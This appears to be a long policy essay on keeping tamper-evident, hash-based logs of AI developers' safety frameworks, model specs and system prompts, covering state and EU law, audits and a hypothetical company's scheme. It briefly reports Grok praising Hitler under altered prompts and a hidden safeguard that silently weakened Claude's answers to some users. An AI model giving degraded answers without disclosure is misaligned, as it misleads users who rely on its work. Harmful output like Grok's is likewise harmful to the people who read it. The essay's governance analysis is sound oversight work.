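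Repeated testing is also expensive. Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly runs on the two GPT models and DeepSeek would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year. Repeating each request enough times to measure random variation could raise the cost a hundredfold, to more than $1 million.

A log of the system's parts would make such testing more informative. If refusals about abortion jumped in the same week that OpenAI logged a new classifier, researchers would know which part to ask about. If refusals jumped without a logged change, the cause might be chance or a part OpenAI had left out of the log.

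## What gives a detected change consequences

A developer that weakens a promise can leave it weakened even after outsiders notice. Browsers enforce certificate logging by rejecting unlogged certificates, but nothing comparable exists for policy documents. The nearest substitutes are laws, contracts, audits and the developer's own rules for approving changes.

### The state laws in California and New York

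California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

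A developer could therefore follow a new text for up to a month before outsiders see it. Anthropic's stricter rule for its RSP requires the company to publish each version by the day it takes effect. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification", so the developer makes the first judgement about which edits count. If SB 53 had applied in April 2025, OpenAI could have argued that dropping its tests of fine-tuned models was too small a change of method to need a justification.

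A developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Gallagher doubts that the penalty deters anyone, given OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion and Anthropic's reported revenue of nearly $20 billion a year, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes. The damage to a company's reputation from a public lawsuit over catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

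SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report violations to the Attorney General. These employees could notice things that outside monitors cannot, such as colleagues working from a different text than the one the developer committed to. If the developer had promised to log every version before using it, an employee could show that the internal file matched no entry in the log.

New York's governor signed the state's law on 19 December 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same 30-day rule. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment cut these figures from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act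 to Align More Closely with California*.

RAISE also creates an office in the state's financial regulator, which may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If it did, the office would have its own copy of each version, so a developer could not easily deny what an earlier version contained.

Neither law requires hashes, signatures or a log. They also don't require developers to keep old versions online, so Anthropic could remove three versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework without breaching a retention rule. The official PDF of SB 53 ends with a dated statement in which the state's Legislative Counsel attests that nobody has altered the document since its release, but legislators did not ask developers for the same assurance.

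### The EU Code and the FTC's warning

SB 53 and RAISE cover frameworks for catastrophic risks, but not model specs. According to Chan, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to submit their model specs to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models (Measure 7.1 of the safety chapter). These companies may also have to document whether their models follow the spec, but probably only for behaviour linked to a systemic risk, such as manipulation.

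The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. On 2 August 2026, under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

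The Code does not require tamper-evident versions either. Submission gives a regulator its own copy, but the public cannot tell whether that copy matches the one on the developer's website. The AI Office could solve this by publishing a hash of each public spec it receives.

In a February 2024 blog post, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, warned AI companies that they might be acting unfairly or deceptively if they started using customers' data for AI training and disclosed this only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to their terms. The post has no legal force, and the agency can withdraw it at any time, but the warning is based on the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The agency had already applied that ban to a retroactive privacy change in a 2004 case against Gateway Learning.

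The warning fits safety documents less well. It concerned companies rewriting the terms under which customers had already handed over their data, whereas a safety framework mostly governs future models. A developer would be at greater risk under the FTC Act if it dropped a safeguard but kept advertising it to customers.

### Federal plans to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended preempting state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. In June, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump had warned them not to.

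That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. Under the draft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

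Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a different draft in September. Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Both bills were still proposals at the time. Regular audits could do more than California's 30-day rule, but a bill that overrode SB 53 without its own publication rule would remove the main legal duty to disclose policy changes.

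### One document for the law and another for the company's own promises

Both state laws penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so it matters which document counts as the framework. Anthropic designated its Frontier Compliance Framework rather than the more detailed RSP. Gallagher charges that the designated framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic can easily comply with it. Anthropic can also weaken the RSP without changing the designated framework.

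When Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the RSP would continue to express its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. This is a reasonable purpose for a second document, because if every ambitious promise exposed a company to penalties, its lawyers would advise it to make fewer. But the arrangement also means the public has a better record of the voluntary policy than of the legally binding one.

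OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its designated framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. It still uses the Preparedness Framework to set out its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI says the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the amount of computing power used in training.

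OpenAI's legal document has some substance. Its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, closely resembles the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. However, it does not specify which safeguards each tier requires, and it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

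Reading only one of the documents can mislead in either direction. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework includes "harmful manipulation" as a risk category, with an approach the company calls exploratory. Someone monitoring only the Preparedness Framework would think OpenAI no longer had a policy on the subject. A log should therefore group each developer's related documents and state which ones the developer has designated under which law.

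The voluntary documents may also have some legal weight. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the designated framework. California could try to use the ban against a developer whose voluntary policy claimed it ran tests that it had stopped running. The Attorney General might also argue that the RSP is a "frontier AI framework", since the law defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A signed log entry would establish what the developer had written and when, leaving the court to decide whether it was misleading.

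### Who has to approve a change

Anthropic's board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes to the RSP. The Trust can object to a change but cannot veto it. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of the company's directors. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before version 3.0 was released. The procedure seems to slow large revisions, though outsiders cannot see what the Trust advised about any of them.

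OpenAI gives its legal staff a larger role in updating its Frontier Governance Framework. They oversee updates and decide which are needed. They present material updates to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a weaker term than approval. OpenAI then publishes a changelog with its justifications within 30 days, which matches California's deadline.

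Outsiders could use a log to check whether a company had followed its own procedure. Anthropic, for example, could have its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust each sign a new version. The Trust's signature would mean only that Anthropic had consulted it, so a version without that signature would show that the company had skipped a step. The Trust could also attach a salted hash of its advice and publish the text later. Directors who overruled the Trust would then know that the public might eventually find out, though this would not give the Trust a veto.

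### Contracts

Customers can act without waiting for an attorney general. A hospital buying access to a model could name the developer's safety framework and model spec in the contract, identify each by its hash and require 30 days' notice of any change. If the developer changed either document without notice, the hospital could cancel the contract or claim an agreed sum. The hash would prevent arguments about which version the parties had agreed to. A government or a large bank might be able to negotiate such a clause, but an individual subscriber is unlikely to.

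Chan describes a US executive order that requires the language models the government buys to be truthful and to disclose ideological judgements. Under the accompanying guidance, agencies can ask vendors about actions that affect how factual a model's answers are. These could plausibly include changes to the spec or the system prompt, though the order does not cover most other behaviour. Chan also says developers could probably give a government customer a less redacted document than the public gets.

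Federal contracts can also weaken state rules. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal agency required secrecy about a safeguard, for instance, the developer might be able to rely on the contract to withhold a change that California would otherwise require it to publish.

### Outside audit

New York's legislators planned to require third-party audits but removed the requirement before passing RAISE, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Auditors could do more than monitors because they can read confidential texts and question staff. They could check whether a company had followed the version in force on the day it released a model, and whether its list of changes was complete. Someone would have to be responsible for checking the list,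 since medical journals rarely acted when they left the equivalent job to interested readers.

Gallagher warns that audits achieve little if the standard demands little. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because in Gallagher's view Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow. In American financial auditing, a nonprofit board of experts, not the audited companies, writes the accounting rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the government to set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

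Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed standards may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical rules, but doubts that the companies should write them either. No independent body yet has the authority to do so.

Karnofsky supports outside review but considers it risky and experimental for a company. Reviewers would see very sensitive information and gain the standing to criticise the company publicly, and the company could not easily answer unfair criticism without revealing secrets. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to do the work. RSP version 3.0 therefore made outside review compulsory only at a very high level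 of capability, although Anthropic began trying it much earlier.

### Does exposure produce better promises or vaguer ones?

Exposure has led some developers to reverse a decision. Anthropic abandoned Fable's hidden safeguard within two days of the first complaints, but OpenAI's narrower wording on fine-tuned models was still in force in August 2026, more than a year after Steven Adler drew attention to it. Customers could see how weakened answers would affect their work and could switch to a competitor, but few would notice the loss of a safety test. Exposure alone is therefore likely to work best where customers care about the change.

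It can also discourage clear promises. Chan warns that developers under pressure to show that their models follow a spec may describe behaviour more vaguely or leave out whatever is hard to achieve. The same applies to safety frameworks. A company that promises to test fine-tuned models can be caught when it stops, but OpenAI's statement in the Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" is almost impossible to break. A policy log would therefore show no violations by a developer that never promised anything specific.

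Anthropic's two documents fit this worry. Once a law attached penalties to a framework, the company designated a thinner text than the one it already had. Fear of penalties may not have been the reason, but we would expect this choice if companies prefer to be held to promises they can easily keep.

Rules about what a policy must contain can limit vagueness. California asks how a developer "approaches" each of ten subjects, while New York asks for a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them, which gives a regulator somewhat firmer grounds for rejecting a vague answer. Monitors could also report when a developer replaces "will" with "may", and compare companies by how much they promise as well as by how often they weaken or withdraw commitments. Comparing them only by the second measure would direct most of the criticism at the companies that promise the most.

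### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. Karnofsky now argues that rigid promises can harm safety because companies make them before they know what will help. Anthropic's earlier policy seemed to require it to protect its model weights against state-backed hackers once its models reached a certain level of capability, which its leaders thought could happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet that deadline except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar.

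The prospect of such a pause made Karnofsky feel pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. The evidence was also often unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. With evidence this unclear, a strict promise might require a company to halt work without being able to persuade anyone else that there was a danger.

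Karnofsky prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic publicly declared a goal of making its models resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), which helped many teams cooperate on work each might otherwise have neglected. Missing such a goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against staff in performance reviews. Karnofsky considers these consequences a strong enough incentive for most purposes.

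Critics reply that embarrassment is too weak when a lot of money is at stake. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost. Gallagher concludes that the RSP's requirements were sound but failed because they applied to Anthropic alone. Karnofsky also thinks that voluntary policies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. The two disagree mainly about whether a company should keep a costly promise until there is regulation.

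Karnofsky's argument against making promises rigid is much weaker against logging them, because a company that has logged one version can still issue a new one the next day. His own approach needs a reliable record, since without one a company can avoid the embarrassment of missing a goal by quietly lowering it first.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, and worries that companies will become afraid to admit and correct mistakes if every loosening of a policy looks dishonourable. Automatic alerts from a log would make this worse if they announced each deletion without the company's reasons. A developer could reduce the problem by logging its reasons together with the new text, so that readers receive both at once.

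### When a developer has good reason to keep quiet

Some changes are too urgent to announce in advance. When Grok began praising Hitler in July 2025, xAI was right to delete a line from its prompt the same day without giving notice. But adding a hash to a log takes seconds, so even an emergency does not justify leaving a change out of the log. The developer could explain the change after dealing with the problem.

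Other details need to stay private for longer. Chan points out that a list of the measurements a company uses to monitor its models could help attackers defeat its safety filters. Both state laws let developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the redacted information for five years.

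A salted commitment would make that last rule easier to enforce. As the laws stand, if an attorney general asked for a redacted passage four years later, the developer could hand over a more flattering one written for the occasion. If the published framework had included a salted hash of each redacted passage, the attorney general could check that the text was the original. The developer would reveal nothing more to the public in the meantime.

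Delayed opening also suits the 30-day rule. A developer could log a salted hash on the day a new framework took effect, then publish the text and the salt within 30 days. This would give it time to prepare its explanation and let readers later confirm which text had applied in the first week. If attackers might exploit a detail, the developer could set a later opening date for that detail when it made the commitment, and explain the delay.

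Cryptographic commitments could even help where Karnofsky thinks companies should not make public promises. He believes that a company should sometimes pause alone, but doubts that anyone can define the right circumstances precisely enough for a public promise, and has written a private document about those circumstances. If Anthropic adopted such a document, it could publish a salted hash now and the text some years later. The company could still depart from the document, and nobody could game the criteria in the meantime. But the company could not rewrite the criteria after a crisis to make its decision look better.

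Secrecy is harder to justify when a hidden rule affects people who don't know about it. A hash of Fable's original safeguard would have let researchers prove months later that Anthropic had weakened their answers, but they would already have relied on those answers. Anthropic could instead have announced from the start that it limited help with building frontier models, and used a hash only for the details of how it detected such requests. That would have answered critics who accepted the restriction but not the secrecy, though people could still have probed the safeguard for weaknesses.

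## A complete scheme worked through and tested on past cases

No AI developer appears to have published a hash commitment to its model spec or safety framework. OpenAI may have come closest in February 2025, when it put the source text of its Model Spec in a public GitHub repository. It said it planned to publish new versions there regularly, and it stopped promising a blog post for every update. Git links each version to the earlier ones by hash, but OpenAI controls the repository and no witness co-signs it. Users can check even less about the models themselves. Audrey Tang's proposal, *Safety cases we can check together*, says developers release them without a published hash.

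Any example of a complete scheme therefore has to be invented. Larch is an imaginary company with a chatbot, a public safety framework and a model spec. The design below shows how Larch could combine salted hashes, a log with independent witnesses, and attested servers.

### What Larch logs

Larch adds an entry to its log whenever one of the three documents changes. Each entry has seven fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
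|---|---|---|
| Document name | Safety framework | Comes from a fixed public list, so Larch can't slip a revision in under a new name |
| Version number | 8 | Lets readers notice a gap or a repeat |
| Previous entry | Hash of the last entry for this document | Puts all versions in one chain |
| Salted hash | Hash of a 32-byte salt joined to the text | Fixes the text before Larch publishes it |
| Effective date | 3 March 2027 | Shows when the version starts to apply |
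| Opening date | 3 March 2027 | Sets a deadline for publishing the text and salt |
| Signature | Two officers sign the other six fields | Stops Larch from disowning the entry, and one employee from acting alone |

The hashed text includes the list of changes and Larch's reasons for them, so the company can't improve its explanation afterwards.

The current version of each document is the highest-numbered one whose effective date has passed. If two entries name the same previous entry, Larch has broken the rule, and anyone can find the pair with a few lines of code. Larch therefore can't commit to both a strict threshold and a lax one, then open whichever looks better. A version can't take effect before its entry is in the log, and staff and servers must reject any text that comes without an inclusion proof.

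Larch also adds an entry for every document each Monday, even if nothing has changed. For a public text, it repeats the current version number and hash. For a hidden one, it uses a fresh salt and a new number, so outsiders can't tell whether the text changed. The witnesses' daily co-signatures show that the log has not grown, but the Monday entry is Larch's own signed statement that a text still applies. An employee who knew that staff were using a different text could show the statement was false.

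Valsorda points out that an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest one. Larch could show a customer version 7, with a valid proof, months after version 8 had replaced it. Valsorda and others are developing an index that would solve this for very large logs. Larch's log is small enough for a reader's software to download the whole list and check for a newer version.

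### A safety framework, a spec and a changing prompt

Larch's board approves version 8 of the safety framework on Monday 1 March 2027. An employee converts it to plain text under published rules, hashes it with a salt and gets two officers to sign the log entry. The log returns a proof within seconds, and the entry gives outsiders two days' notice that a change is coming. On Wednesday, when the version takes effect, Larch posts the text, the salt and the proof. A browser extension can then check the posted file against the log, and would warn the next reader if Larch later swapped the file.

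The model spec has 400 clauses, six of which Larch withholds because they describe how the model recognises requests for help with weapons. Larch hashes each clause with a salt, combines the hashes in a tree, and logs the top hash. It then publishes 394 clauses with their salts, but only the hashes of the other six. Readers can therefore tell that six clauses are missing and where they belong.

The list of changes must include the number of withheld clauses that have changed, which readers can check when those clauses are opened. For the public clauses, software can list every difference. Such a list would improve on announcements such as OpenAI's entry in *Model Release Notes* (2026) for the 18 August Model Spec update. OpenAI named four changes, including a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and mentioned "a few other small changes and copy edits".

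The system prompt is harder because Larch revises it about three times a week and tests variants on small groups of users. Larch logs a single manifest that lists every variant, its salted hash and its share of users, such as 90, 5 and 5 per cent. If it logged each variant as a separate document, it could get around the rule of one current version by giving every experiment a new name. Starting or ending a test creates a new version of the manifest. Attested servers load only the variants on the current manifest, and each conversation comes with a signed note of which variant the server used. Larch publishes each text 90 days after replacing it, although users may well extract it from the chatbot sooner.

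Larch must also define what counts as the prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compares eight companies and lists only Anthropic and xAI as publishing prompts for their leading models. Anthropic's published prompts cover its apps but not the API, the service through which other businesses use its models. Simon Willison also found that the published prompts left out the descriptions of some tools. The manifest should cover everything that Larch's software places before the user's first message, on every service.

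The Future of Life Institute counted between one and three updates for each of five recent Claude models, far fewer than three a week. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic revises its prompts less often than Larch does or the published record leaves out short tests.

### Size and cost

Anthropic published nine versions of its RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Six versions a year is therefore a generous assumption for Larch's framework, and the same figure seems reasonable for its spec.

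| Document | New versions a year | Monday entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 6 | 52 | 58 |
| Model spec | 6 | 52 | 58 |
| System prompt | 156 | 52 | 208 |
| All three | 168 | 156 | 324 |

At about 200 bytes an entry, the log would grow by 65 kilobytes a year, which is less than the file size of many photographs. An inclusion proof would need at most nine hashes after one year and twelve after ten. With the checkpoint and the witnesses' signatures, a complete proof would take up one or two kilobytes.

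Valsorda's keyserver is a rough guide to how much programming Larch would need. Valsorda added a full transparency log to it with 472 new lines of code. About 43 of those lines handle co-signing by witnesses, which charge nothing. Another 125 or so hide users' email addresses, and Larch wouldn't need those lines because its document names are public.

Larch would have more to build, including the conversion to plain text, the tree of clauses and the checks on staff software. As a rough guess, one engineer could build all this in two or three months, and the log's server would cost a few hundred dollars a year. Larch would also need someone for a few hours a week to prepare files, look after the keys and open texts on time.

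Outside readers would need time too, about 12 to 84 hours a year for the twelve revisions of the framework and spec, at one to seven hours per comparison. Prompt revisions are usually shorter. At 15 minutes each, 156 of them would take another 39 hours.

Attestation could cost far more than everything else combined. A 20 per cent slowdown, the figure cited for one kind of NVIDIA chip, would cost Larch at least $200 million a year if it spent $1 billion a year running its models. Larch could sensibly start with the log and add attestation later. Until then, its servers could still refuse unlogged prompts, but outsiders would have to trust Larch's claim that they did.

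### Parts from three published designs

Larch could use parts of three proposals from 2026. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that organisations keep an internal record of technical events, such as prompt changes and test results, and of human decisions. The record would name the person responsible for each approval or waiver and give the reason. Larch's log shows which framework was in force on a given day, and an audit trail would add who approved a release that day and why.

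A case from 2025 shows why the order of decisions matters. On 14 May, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote in its RSP. The old footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic announced the change and published a redline. But without an audit trail that dated both decisions, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had decided to apply ASL-3 to the model before or after narrowing the standard.

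Ojewale and colleagues' proof of concept is a small Python library in which each event includes a hash of the one before, and a checking program recomputes the whole chain. This catches an edit if the later hashes aren't updated to match. But someone who controls the file could change an early event and recalculate every later hash, or cut off the end, and the program would still report no problem. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamps or a transparency log as optional extras. Larch would need one of them, and could include the latest hash of its audit trail in each Monday entry.

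*AEX* could supply the signed notes that users receive. Under this protocol, a company signs a statement linking a customer's request to the answer. If trusted software rewrites the request on the way, for example by adding instructions, it signs a receipt linking the original and rewritten versions. A customer can insist on a signed statement, and a service that can't provide one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. However, the protocol can't rule out a hidden prompt, because a dishonest company could sign a false account of what it ran. Larch would still need attested servers to rule one out.

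The closest match to Larch's log is in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) describes a register in which organisations list the AI systems they use. Each field has its own salted hash, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, and corrections appear as new entries. The register's operator signs and publishes the latest hash at least once a day. The draft is one person's proposal, not an IETF standard, and will expire in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

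Larch couldn't adopt the draft unchanged. Reilly bans prompts from the register, even as commitments, to protect personal data. Taken literally, the ban would also exclude system prompts. The draft also sets a minimum salt length but not a fixed one, which leaves some room for an operator to shift bytes between the salt and the text. Larch avoids this by always using 32-byte salts.

Reilly's most useful idea for Larch is a signed statement of completeness, which an operator should issue at least every quarter. The operator states what the register is supposed to cover, how it looked for missing systems and which gaps it knows about. Reilly accepts that this won't detect an omission. But if one is found later, the operator will have signed a false statement, not just left something out.

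### Past cases under Larch's rules

Suppose each company in the past cases had honestly followed Larch's rules for the same three kinds of document, with attested servers and at least one active monitor.

| Case | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's military-use ban (2024) and Google's weapons pledge (2025) | Missed, because neither text is one of the three documents | Which documents the company logs |
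| Anthropic's ASL-4 promise (2024) | Missed; the log would show a new version but not the dropped promise | Whether the list of changes is complete |
| Grok's unauthorised prompts (February and May 2025) | Probably prevented | The second signature, and servers that refuse unlogged prompts |
| OpenAI's dropped tests of fine-tuned models (April 2025) | Missed | Whether the list of changes is complete |
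| Grok's outdated instructions (July 2025) | Revealed sooner, when servers refused to load them | The rule of one current version |
| The nine replaced files that Zhu found | Revealed, probably within a day | Comparing the posted file with the logged hash |
| RSP version 3.0 (February 2026) | Already public | Anthropic's announcement |
| OpenAI's reading of its safeguards rule for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Missed | What the text means |
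| Withdrawn versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Partly revealed; readers could authenticate an old copy but not recover a lost one | Whether anyone kept the text |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard (June 2026) | Missed | Whether the company logs its safeguards |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule for Astra (August 2026) | Missed; up to eleven days sooner if the company also logged internal rules | Which documents the company logs |
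| The "copy edits" to OpenAI's Model Spec (August 2026) | Revealed the same day, though readers can already compare the public versions | A clause-by-clause comparison |

The scheme works best on Grok and the replaced files, where a computer can compare a text with a hash. A small addition to the scheme might change the result for two of the misses.

When OpenAI dropped its tests of fine-tuned models, Larch's rules would have required the company to log the new framework and the incomplete list of changes, and every proof would have passed. Steven Adler found the omission within a day, so an automatic alert could have revealed it only hours sooner.

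It would have helped more to require a signed statement of completeness, saying that OpenAI's list of changes included every passage that removed or narrowed a commitment. OpenAI called the list "key changes", so leaving one out broke no promise. Under this requirement, the omission would have made a signed statement false, which could have had legal consequences under a law like California's. OpenAI might have replied that it had only described its testing methods in more detail. Software could help test that reply by listing every sentence in the old version that has no close match in the new one. But after a complete rewrite such as RSP version 3.0, the software's list would be very long, and someone would have to read it.

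The scheme would have missed Fable's hidden safeguard because none of the three documents covered it. Hashing every part of the system would cover such cases, and *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes including those hashes in the server's attestation. The company would also sign each change to its rules for filtering or steering answers and record it in a tamper-evident log. Authorised auditors would compare the rules with the behaviour the company had promised.

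Even so, the hashes alone would not have exposed the safeguard at launch. Fable was a new model, so all its hashes would have been new, and nobody could have told from them that one belonged to a program that weakened answers. Outsiders would first have seen a hash change two days later, when Anthropic replaced the safeguard. An auditor could have caught the safeguard before release by comparing the rules with the constitution.

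Anthropic's own disclosure revealed the safeguard faster than the hashes would have. The passage was in a 319-page system card, and a reader, Jonathon Ready, drew attention to it within a day of the release, according to Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. If Anthropic had left the passage out, probably only an auditor, a whistleblower or a very lucky set of tests would have revealed the safeguard.
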